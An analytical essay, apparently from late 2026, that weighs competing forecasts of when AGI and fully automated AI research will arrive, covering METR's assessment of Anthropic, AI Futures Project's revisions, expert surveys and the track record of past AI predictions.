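The AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, so nobody knows whether Anthropic's models are also improving twice as fast at managing a project or choosing a research question. This is the largest gap in the evidence, and more openness about the data would not close it.

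The index could also miss progress. METR observes that mathematics scores have not accelerated much, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A score built from many test questions may barely move when a model becomes able to solve a famous open problem. But people can usually check the proofs of such problems, so solving them is only weak evidence about an AI's judgment.

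Naam sees no acceleration in real work at OpenAI, either in his September essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, or in his later comparison with METR's chart. There he put the agents' 80% horizon at only about 16 minutes.

Naam and METR could both be right. A researcher who sends Claude ten ideas and keeps the best result can work much faster even if most attempts fail, and Naam's measure doesn't capture that gain. Slow growth in reliable work is a more serious problem for the claim that AI will soon do research without people. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time only on 15-minute tasks, someone still has to check nearly everything it does. But Naam's figures cover about four months at OpenAI and METR's cover a year at Anthropic, so neither can show whether the two companies are following the same trend.

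Public scores for the industry as a whole fit Naam's steady rate better. In August 2026, AI Futures Project put growth in Epoch's index at about 15 points a year, close to Anthropic's 15.5 before its acceleration, though the two indices use different benchmarks, so their points aren't strictly comparable. Zvi concedes that the released models alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace, so the public case for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on the three unreleased models. Epoch can test that case once Anthropic releases models as strong as those three. If they score as Anthropic's figures imply, Epoch's index should show the faster growth too.

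## How forecasters weigh the hurdles against automated research

Many forecasters changed their dates within days of METR's November assessment, before anyone outside Anthropic could test it properly. To get a date from such evidence, a forecaster has to estimate how likely AI is to take over AI research soon and speed it up dramatically, and how long the remaining hurdles will last if it doesn't.

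### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil have long disagreed on both. In Kokotajlo's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI agents become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That same spring, Erdil told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected a complete "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could do any remote job, around 2045.

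Erdil based his date mainly on the hurdles. While still at Epoch AI, he debated the question with his colleague Matthew Barnett in *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*. According to a forum post, *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. Erdil thought that agency, the ability to pursue goals on one's own, was a much harder problem than the specialised skills AI was already good at. The poster had not listened to the recording, so the figures may not be exact.

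On 27 November 2026, Patel published a conversation between Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo. They agreed on much more than Patel had expected. They disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%, or "10-20%" over the next three years when he explained his view. In April 2025, Erdil had given only about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold within the next ten years. The two events aren't identical, but he has clearly moved towards Kokotajlo's view.

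Erdil thinks the decisive question is whether better AI can keep speeding up research with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data, and he doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it can. Kokotajlo puts more weight on how close companies already seem to fully automating their research. He thinks full automation is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He still expects the faster research to close gaps such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data.

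Kokotajlo's forecast requires both automation and acceleration, so each must be more likely than the two together. If the chance of full automation before 2029 is 80% and the chance that an explosion soon follows is 65%, the combined chance is 52%. Someone who accepts the 80% but gives the second step only 25% gets a combined chance of 20%. Two people could therefore agree that AI will soon do AI research by itself and still disagree as much as Erdil and Kokotajlo do.

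Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. In 2025 he gave 2045 for remote work, even though full automation sounds like the harder milestone. For 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives that year, Erdil was wrong about an intelligence explosion, but if it doesn't, Kokotajlo may only have been a year or two early.

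### Why a small disagreement moves the median by a decade

Both men said the difference between their probabilities was not huge. Yet a simple calculation shows that a difference of this size can move a median by ten years. The calculation is an illustration and represents nobody's actual forecast.

Suppose AGI can arrive in one of two ways. There is a probability *p* that automated research succeeds and brings AGI by 2030. If it doesn't, people and AI have to work through the hurdles more slowly, and half of the remaining probability resolves every 15 years. The chance that AGI has still not arrived *t* years after 2030 is then

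(1 − *p*) × 2^(−*t*/15)

The median is the year when this chance falls to one half:

median = 2030 + 15 × log₂(2 × (1 − *p*))

| Probability *p* of the fast route | Median year | Chance that AGI arrives after 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2045 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 2043 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 2040 | 32% |
| 0.4 | 2034 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2030 | 20% |

Raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.5 brings the median forward by ten years, but the chance of waiting until after 2050 only falls from 32% to 20%. The disagreement looks larger in the medians than it is because the median is simply the date when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The fast route alone can supply that 50% when *p* = 0.5, but with a lower *p* some of it has to come from the slow route, where probability builds up gradually.

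The length of the slow route changes the median only for forecasters who doubt the fast route. If half of the remaining probability takes 30 years to resolve instead of 15, the median moves from 2040 to 2050 for *p* = 0.2 and from 2034 to 2038 for *p* = 0.4, but stays at 2030 for *p* = 0.5. A forecaster can therefore believe that continual learning or good judgment would take decades of ordinary research and still have a median of 2030. Evidence that the hurdles are real would change that median only if it also lowered the forecaster's confidence in automated research.

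### AI Futures Project's revisions

AI Futures Project has published its reasons for each change in its dates, so its updates show how new evidence affects a forecast. The table gives the forecasters' overall views, which they reach by running their models and then using judgment to adjust the results.

| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Scenario with superintelligence by early 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 | Original forecast |
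| December 2025 | Automated Coder in 2030 | Automated Coder in mid-2032 | AI helps research less before it can do all the coding |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 | Time horizons are doubling faster, and coding agents have become much more useful |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 | Automated Coder in January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
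| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The December revision was mostly a correction. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that, with Lifland's central estimates, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding. The old model ignored diminishing returns, so a lasting doubling of research speed would have doubled the pace of progress forever. It also had a bug that overstated how much early AI helps. Expecting slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and accounting for the computing power needed to run experiments added about another. Changes to various other estimates added the remaining year.

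Kokotajlo felt at the time that Automated Coder could hardly be more than five years away. He thought this intuition was probably wrong, so he mostly went with the model and added a year for caution. He also thought benchmark progress would more likely than not slow down within a year or two, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. But he listed evidence that would move his dates earlier, such as benchmark trends continuing at the same pace and AI revenue growing at least fourfold in 2026.

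Newspapers made the December change look larger than it was. AI Futures Project published a clarification in January 2026, and a summary on Longterm Wiki explains that the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent had compared the old most likely year with the new median. These forecasts have long tails of late dates, so the most likely year usually comes before the median, and comparing the two can suggest that a forecaster's view has changed when it hasn't.

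By April 2026 the slowdown Kokotajlo had expected had not come. AI Futures Project had data on newer models and a better set of METR tasks, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for Automated Coder from three years to one. At four months per doubling, this change alone brings Automated Coder's date forward by more than six months (log₂ 3 × 4). Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of more than 2.5 billion dollars nine months after its release. The dates for TED-AI, which can match top experts at virtually everything, also moved about a year and a half earlier.

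The August update by Lifland and colleagues changed Lifland's median by only about half a year. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, put Automated Coder in January 2029.

Three months later, all of them forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive during 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. SAR is a later milestone than Automated Coder, so the change is larger than it looks in the table. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

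METR's estimate was the biggest reason. In August, even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the model had been wrong, but they couldn't confidently say why.

They could also have concluded that METR's estimate was probably too high. Suppose that before the report there was a 4% chance that AI was speeding up progress that much, and that METR had an 80% chance of reporting such a figure if it was true and a 20% chance if it wasn't. After the report, the chance would be only about 14%. A forecaster who accepts METR's figure must therefore have trusted the August model very little, or think METR very unlikely to make such an error. Distrusting the model is reasonable, since Lifland and his colleagues have never treated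 its output as their real probabilities, and its forecast had already been off by years once.

Lifland and colleagues tried several new extrapolations after the report. One assumes that AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent pace with no further acceleration, and gives SAR in July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Claude automates gives late 2027, and extending the speed-up that Anthropic's employees report gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that match METR's figure, the median was February 2027. The median was later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because most runs that reached 1.7 in November had been rising faster than that.

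The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic, including its employees' opinions and Claude's own ratings. An error in those data would affect several of the methods. Lifland and colleagues also say they wrote the post quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think any such errors are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

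All three revisions since December moved the dates earlier. A forecaster who has fully accounted for what they know should be about as likely to move the dates later as earlier, so this run could mean that the forecasters react too slowly. But three revisions would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance.

### Other readings of the same evidence

Zvi thinks many people reacted too slowly and some are now overreacting. He writes that he changed his views only slightly after METR's report because he had already made the major changes when Anthropic and OpenAI described their own pace. Others had expected much less. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If companies do nothing to slow down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see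 nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He objects to treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, but he also thinks ruling it out is a clear mistake.

Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings in his own explainer but has since become less comfortable with the conclusions people draw from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait usually doubt the next step, in which an AI that is superhuman at research becomes better than top experts at nearly everything. They expect this to require data from other fields that researchers can't collect quickly. METR's report contains no evidence about this step, so they have no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds their doubt plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

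The November forecast depends heavily on that step being short. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of SAR during 2027 and a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028. If TED-AI can only come after SAR, the forecaster must expect TED-AI to follow by the end of the year in about five out of seven cases where SAR arrives in 2027. That leaves a few months for AI to match the best people in law, management and every other profession. If the step takes three years, both forecasts about AI research could be right and TED-AI would still not arrive until about 2030.

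After METR's report, Tom Davidson of Forethought updated strongly towards an early date for fully automated AI research, because AI is already speeding research up more than he expected and is improving faster (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, which also depends on the strength of the feedback loop.

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam estimated in September that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also concluded that progress was probably not yet self-sustaining, but their central figures fell short by a factor of less than two. Naam published his estimate before METR's report, and he acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

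Patel still believes in the hurdles, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030. He explains in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* that he used to doubt AI could improve itself explosively, because he expected shortages of computing power and of data from human experts. In November 2026, he still said it was "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

Patel's main reason is an analogy with mathematics, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and Patel says that one has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in the field, in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best, where great persistence uncovers many results that people have missed. The analogy works well for problems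 that researchers can test cheaply. It is weaker for decisions about a large training run, because a company may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to find out whether its idea works, while a mathematician can check a proof without that expense.

Some of the most influential people in AI safety now fear that very little time is left. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his personal estimate of a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) treats the most extreme of these warnings as outliers. It found that even among people who worry about AI taking over, most think such dangers are more likely to be a few years away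 than a few months. But some former sceptics have partly changed their minds.

### What larger groups expect

Surveys give later dates than most of these forecasters do, but the main ones all predate METR's assessment and so can't reflect it. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median in AI Impacts' answers from December 2024 was 2042. In April and May 2026, FRI surveyed its panel of experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and revise them at any time, has two questions about general AI, and its figures in the table are from 26 July 2026.

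| Survey | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2042 |
| FRI, experts, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, assuming they do before 2100 | 2050 |
| FRI, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |

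The two Metaculus dates are four years apart because the tests differ. The weaker milestone requires one system to pass a few tests in language, school mathematics and a classic video game. The stronger one adds a long conversation in which judges try to identify the machine, and a robot that can build a model car from the instructions. Neither milestone requires competence in every occupation, so these forecasters don't necessarily disagree with FRI's experts by 18 years.

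FRI's experts seem to give automated research very little weight. Their answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), and that covers every route to AGI, including automated research. AI Futures Project puts the chance of a similar milestone before 2028 at 35% or more. The hurdles alone can't explain the difference, because Patel and Kokotajlo take several of them seriously too. FRI's experts must doubt either that AI will soon do the research or that automated research would get past the hurdles quickly.

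AI Futures Project gives surveys little weight in its forecasts. In December 2025, it argued that most experts don't seem to have thought much about when AGI will arrive, and that their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Researchers asked for the chance of a milestone by 2040 tend to give later forecasts than those asked for the year when the chance reaches 50%. This is a fair criticism, but people who have spent years thinking about AGI dates aren't a neutral sample either, because those who expect AGI soon have the strongest reason to study it. The 2,778 researchers surveyed at least include many who had no particular interest in the answer.

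In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This question was about the method, not the date, so someone can agree with the 76% and still expect the missing ideas within five years, although people often cite the figure as evidence that AGI is far off. The respondents also answered before companies had shown how far reinforcement learning could take existing models, and "current approaches" may have meant something narrower to them than it would now.

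### The leaders of AI laboratories

People who build AI tend to expect AGI earlier than academics do. At the end of 2025, the most optimistic people at Anthropic and OpenAI were naming 2027 and 2028, according to AI Futures Project. The leaders of Google DeepMind gave slightly later dates. Demis Hassabis said in the summer of 2025 that there was about a 50% chance of AGI within five years. His co-founder Shane Legg told Patel in 2023 that he gave an even chance of AGI by 2028. Legg's date has hardly changed since about 2000, when he was predicting the late 2020s.

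Hassabis puts AGI only five to ten years away, though he believes it might need one or two more big breakthroughs. That is enough time for two if each takes as long as the reasoning models did. But he can't know how long it will take to find an idea that nobody has had yet.

These leaders have a financial interest in what they predict. Predicting an early date for AGI helps a company raise money for chips and recruit researchers who want to be there when it arrives. It may also encourage governments to regulate, which a company could prefer to avoid. Their employees' views don't always follow this interest. Erdil, for example, works at Google DeepMind and has a median forecast of 2040. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board and wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models from theft.

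Leaders and their staff also know things that outsiders don't, such as the results of unreleased models. In its April update, AI Futures Project gave a little weight to company researchers who kept saying that automated research was coming sooner than the forecasters expected. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies thought Automated Coder possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in its favour. By the same reasoning, researchers who disagree but stay silent should count against it, but outsiders can't know how many there are.

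### The case for a broad distribution

Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that the evidence is too weak to predict a precise date for AGI, so people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates and plan for all of them. Some people should work on what has to be ready if AGI comes within two years, but slower work, such as training researchers or building institutions, also makes sense because AGI might take 20 years.

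Several of the best-known forecasts are already very broad. In August, the middle 80% of Lifland's distribution for Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He expects time horizons to reach the human level near the early end of that range, and says nobody knows how much recursive self-improvement would speed up progress. He allows for dates after 2045 mainly because he might be fundamentally wrong about everything.

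Alexander's spread also covers only the technology, not how quickly companies adopt it. Once AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, he thinks there is a 50% chance that it will actually be doing half of them within ten years, and a 25% chance within three. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable for them.

Kokotajlo's distribution for Automated Coder was much narrower in August, with its middle 80% running from January 2027 to April 2030. Evidence should narrow a forecast, but his median had moved earlier by about two years in the previous eight months, which is more than half the width of that range. Lifland, a careful forecaster, moved his forecast by three years because of one report, so a later report could plausibly lead him to move it back.

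The wide range of forecast dates matters because early and late dates call for different plans. Zvi, who is more worried about 2027 than most people, says a plan is no good if it assumes the crucial events will come after 2027, or if it has no fallback in case they do.

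## How earlier forecasts and predicted obstacles fared

When forecasters disagree by decades, checking their earlier forecasts is one way to decide whom to believe. Many AI forecasts can now be checked, but most are about benchmarks, and someone can predict test scores well without knowing how far a high score is from general intelligence.

### Forecasts of benchmark progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts, including his own, with about 18 months of results, up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were almost the only people who expected too much. Todd thinks anyone who took their six-month predictions and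 allowed 6 to 18 months would have done quite well.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

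Todd's forecasts in the table were too slow, even though he expected faster progress than most people did. The median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) panel expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. FRI concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

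Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise from a low starting point. A score that starts at 2% and doubles at regular intervals goes to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. Someone who sees the first step and expects two more points each time will predict 10% instead of 32%.

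Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 it asked 169 experts and superforecasters about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and other subjects, and 38 of the 172 questions have since resolved. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts in the field 8.6%. Over four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Both groups expected far more progress than there was on cheap green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they don't seem to underestimate technology in general.

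Todd's "almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. Respondents underestimated the result on the hacking test Cybench by 20 points, but they expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, where the best system reached only 81%.

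The misses are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. A forecaster who failed to foresee the faster trend after 2024 would have underestimated progress on nearly every benchmark, so a dozen bad forecasts may come from one mistake. Someone who has since corrected that mistake, as Todd says he had by the end of 2025, may now forecast well.

### AI 2027 and the company leaders

*AI 2027* made unusually specific predictions, and two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared how long each change took with how long it took in the scenario. For example, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and October 2025. The scenario had valuations at that level by June, so the rise took about six months instead of two, or a third of the predicted pace.

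Overall, they put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they revised this to about 75%. The original data also gives an average of 75% if each prediction is counted separately instead of grouped by category, though they consider that a worse measure. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, far below the predicted 85%, but faults OpenAI later found in the benchmark may explain part of the shortfall.

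If events from April 2025 onward unfold at 75% of the scenario's pace, those it places in 2027, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. This assumes the rest of the scenario is right, which the grades for 2025 can't confirm. The scenario later accelerates because AI speeds up research, and Lifland and Kokotajlo found that this speed-up was behind schedule in 2025. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the speed-up has since grown a lot, but neither result tests whether it would lead to superintelligence within a year.

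Company leaders have made bolder claims with less detail. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* doubted that the 90% figure was true even at Anthropic. A year after the forecast, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) said that AI might well be generating 90% of new lines of code by then. If the forecast was about lines, it was therefore only months late. *2025 in AI predictions* judges it false "in the relevant sense" because a count of lines is a poor measure of who does the work.

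*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, counts one success in five settled predictions. The failures it lists include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, and vague predictions are hard to grade. *AI 2027* made a prediction similar to Altman's, that AI would work more like an employee in 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that passage "fairly accurate".

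### Obstacles that AI has passed

Sceptics have often named a task that AI would not manage without general intelligence or a new method. Chess is the oldest well-known case. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat every human player would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years later than Simon and Newell had predicted. It examined around 200 million positions a second and could do nothing but play chess, so Hofstadter was wrong that the task required general intelligence.

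François Chollet designed the first ARC test in 2019 to be a much better sign of general ability than existing tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Chollet argued that larger models alone would not be enough and that AI needed new designs. For almost five years the results seemed to support him. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024, when systems that used far more computation on each puzzle began to solve most of them. OpenAI's o3 used about $4,500 of computation per task, and a year later GPT-5.2 needed $12.

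Chollet was therefore partly right, because bigger models had not been enough and developers needed another method. But they found one quickly, and they built it on the kind of language model he had doubted.

The second version came out in March 2025, with puzzles that require several dependent steps and resist brute-force search. By February 2026 the best system had reached 84.6%. Vahdati and colleagues still saw a fundamental weakness, because every kind of system scored much lower on each new version, and they considered interactive learning unsolved. Seven months later GPT-6 Astra did well on the third version, which tests interactive learning. The lower scores were also weak evidence of a fundamental limit, because the designers had studied what earlier systems did badly and made the new puzzles harder in those respects.

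ARC's designers announced the second version in 2022, well before any system passed the first, so it would be unfair to say they simply changed the standard after systems had met it. But each version has lasted less time than the one before. The first lasted about five years and the second about one, and scores on the third rose from almost nothing to more than 60% in some six months.

In mathematics, forecasters expected slower progress than occurred at every level of difficulty. Steinhardt and his colleagues commissioned forecasts in 2021 for a set of school competition problems, and progress on them was much faster than predicted (Steinhardt 2022, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*). The Olympiad result came next. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports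 that their median answer was about 2054.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not formally validated it, and doing so may take years, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems. Todd had given only a 7% chance of a solution like OpenAI's by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict one, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

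The survey's median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 12 years earlier than its date for the mathematics problem, so the researchers apparently expected general AI to come first. If the OpenAI proof is correct, AI has done what they thought would take longest while it still fails at most freelance projects. They misjudged the order of the milestones as well as the speed, so their mistake gives little reason to think that the other milestones are now close.

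Forecasting itself is the newest example, and it requires more judgment than chess does. In 2025 the newsletter Telling the Future argued that language models might be the wrong tool for predicting political and social events. Its *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) retracts this and says AI is now close to skilled human forecasters, though the writer works with an AI forecasting company. An independent comparison in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) supports the revised view. A team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasting systems by only 0.26 points per question, too little to distinguish from chance, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals each still beat every AI system.

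Telling the Future concludes that AI systems progressed partly because forecasting needs less judgment than it had seemed to. People rely on judgment when proper research would take too long, but an AI system can look up how often similar events have happened and read the original documents for every question. Deep Blue did without a chess master's understanding in much the same way. An AI system could therefore match professional forecasters and still choose research projects badly, because nobody gives researchers a list of precise questions.

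### Two lessons from the same history

Optimists conclude from these cases that the remaining obstacles will also fall faster than sceptics expect. Sceptics reply that AI has passed one supposed test of general intelligence after another and still isn't general.

A list of obstacles AI has overcome makes the optimists' lesson look stronger than it is, because it leaves out the obstacles that lasted. A fairer test starts with milestones chosen in advance. In 2016, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 such milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers about seven years later. It judged that, overall, they had neither overestimated nor underestimated the pace of progress. By then, AI had begun to write high-school essays but still couldn't fold laundry or play Angry Birds well. Driverless cars have also taken much longer than their developers expected.

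Sceptics have been most wrong about tasks where a program can check the answer immediately, such as chess, the ARC puzzles and much of mathematics. Those errors are a poor reason to dismiss the obstacles of learning on the job or judging long projects, where feedback is slow. The forecasting result is a partial exception because answers arrive only after weeks or months, but each question eventually has a definite answer, so developers have many past cases on which to test their systems.

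The sceptics' lesson has held every time so far, but it would hold for every obstacle except the last. If someone had given each of the four tasks above a 10% chance of being the last obstacle, the chance that none of them was would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the outcome should hardly surprise them. If they had given each task a 50% chance, that figure would be only about 6%. The record is therefore strong evidence against claims that passing a particular test will amount to AGI, but it doesn't show how many obstacles are left.

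The record of past obstacles doesn't show how long the remaining ones will last. The three versions of the ARC benchmark suggest that later obstacles may be overcome faster, which would keep the total wait for general AI short even if many remain. But all three versions consist of automatically scored puzzles, and no comparable series of tests exists for work such as management.

### Forecasts that bear on general ability

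Forecasts about real work by AI, its economic effects or the arrival of AGI are more informative than benchmark forecasts about whether higher scores lead to general ability. Few of them have resolved, and the results are mixed.

AI revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected, and so did AI's share of everyday work. Todd reports that most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. These results suggest that AI became useful somewhat sooner than the typical forecaster thought. But most forecasters, Todd included, also correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. As Hanania notes in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, people who said AI would improve very fast have been right, but the transformation of the world that others predicted hasn't happened yet. In an older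 forecasting tournament that Open Philanthropy analysed, benchmark progress also exceeded the forecasts, while economic indicators fell somewhat below them.

Gary Marcus was very wrong about mathematics, but his forecast for a broader set of tasks was more accurate. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this correct and says that AI could perhaps do one of the tasks, on reading comprehension.

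*AI 2027* offers the most direct comparison between test-like and real work. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that METR's 80% time horizon grew in 2025 at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published chart, which contained an error. Naam compares the scenario with real research tasks at OpenAI in autumn 2026 and finds that its task lengths are more than a hundred times too long. *AI 2027* was forecasting METR-style tasks and expected real ones to be harder, so this isn't simply a failed forecast, but it does mean that a forecast that predicted the benchmark well was a very poor guide to real work.

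Forecasts of AGI itself have a bad record. In 1970 Marvin Minsky reportedly expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. In 1988 Hans Moravec expected humanlike computers by about 2010. The anonymous list Boys Who Cried AI notes that his forecast of computing power held up but his forecast of ability didn't. Anyone who extrapolates benchmark scores could make the same mistake, predicting the scores correctly but misjudging what machines will be able to do.

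A more recent forecast has also passed its date. In *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, Marcus cites an August 2023 podcast in which Amodei expected AGI in two to three years. Todd's rule allows for up to three times the wait that company leaders predict, but he based it on predictions for the next few months, and nothing in his data supports extending it to years. If the rule did hold over such long periods, AGI would arrive no later than 2029 to 2032.

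Failed AGI forecasts can't settle whether AGI is still far off, because predictions that it would have arrived by now would be wrong even if it were close. They count mainly against forecasters who were nearly certain. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance of AGI by now has lost little credibility, since they also gave an 80% chance that it wouldn't be here.

Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In FRI's 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risks to humanity. Individual forecasters also didn't beat a simple rule that extended existing trends, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

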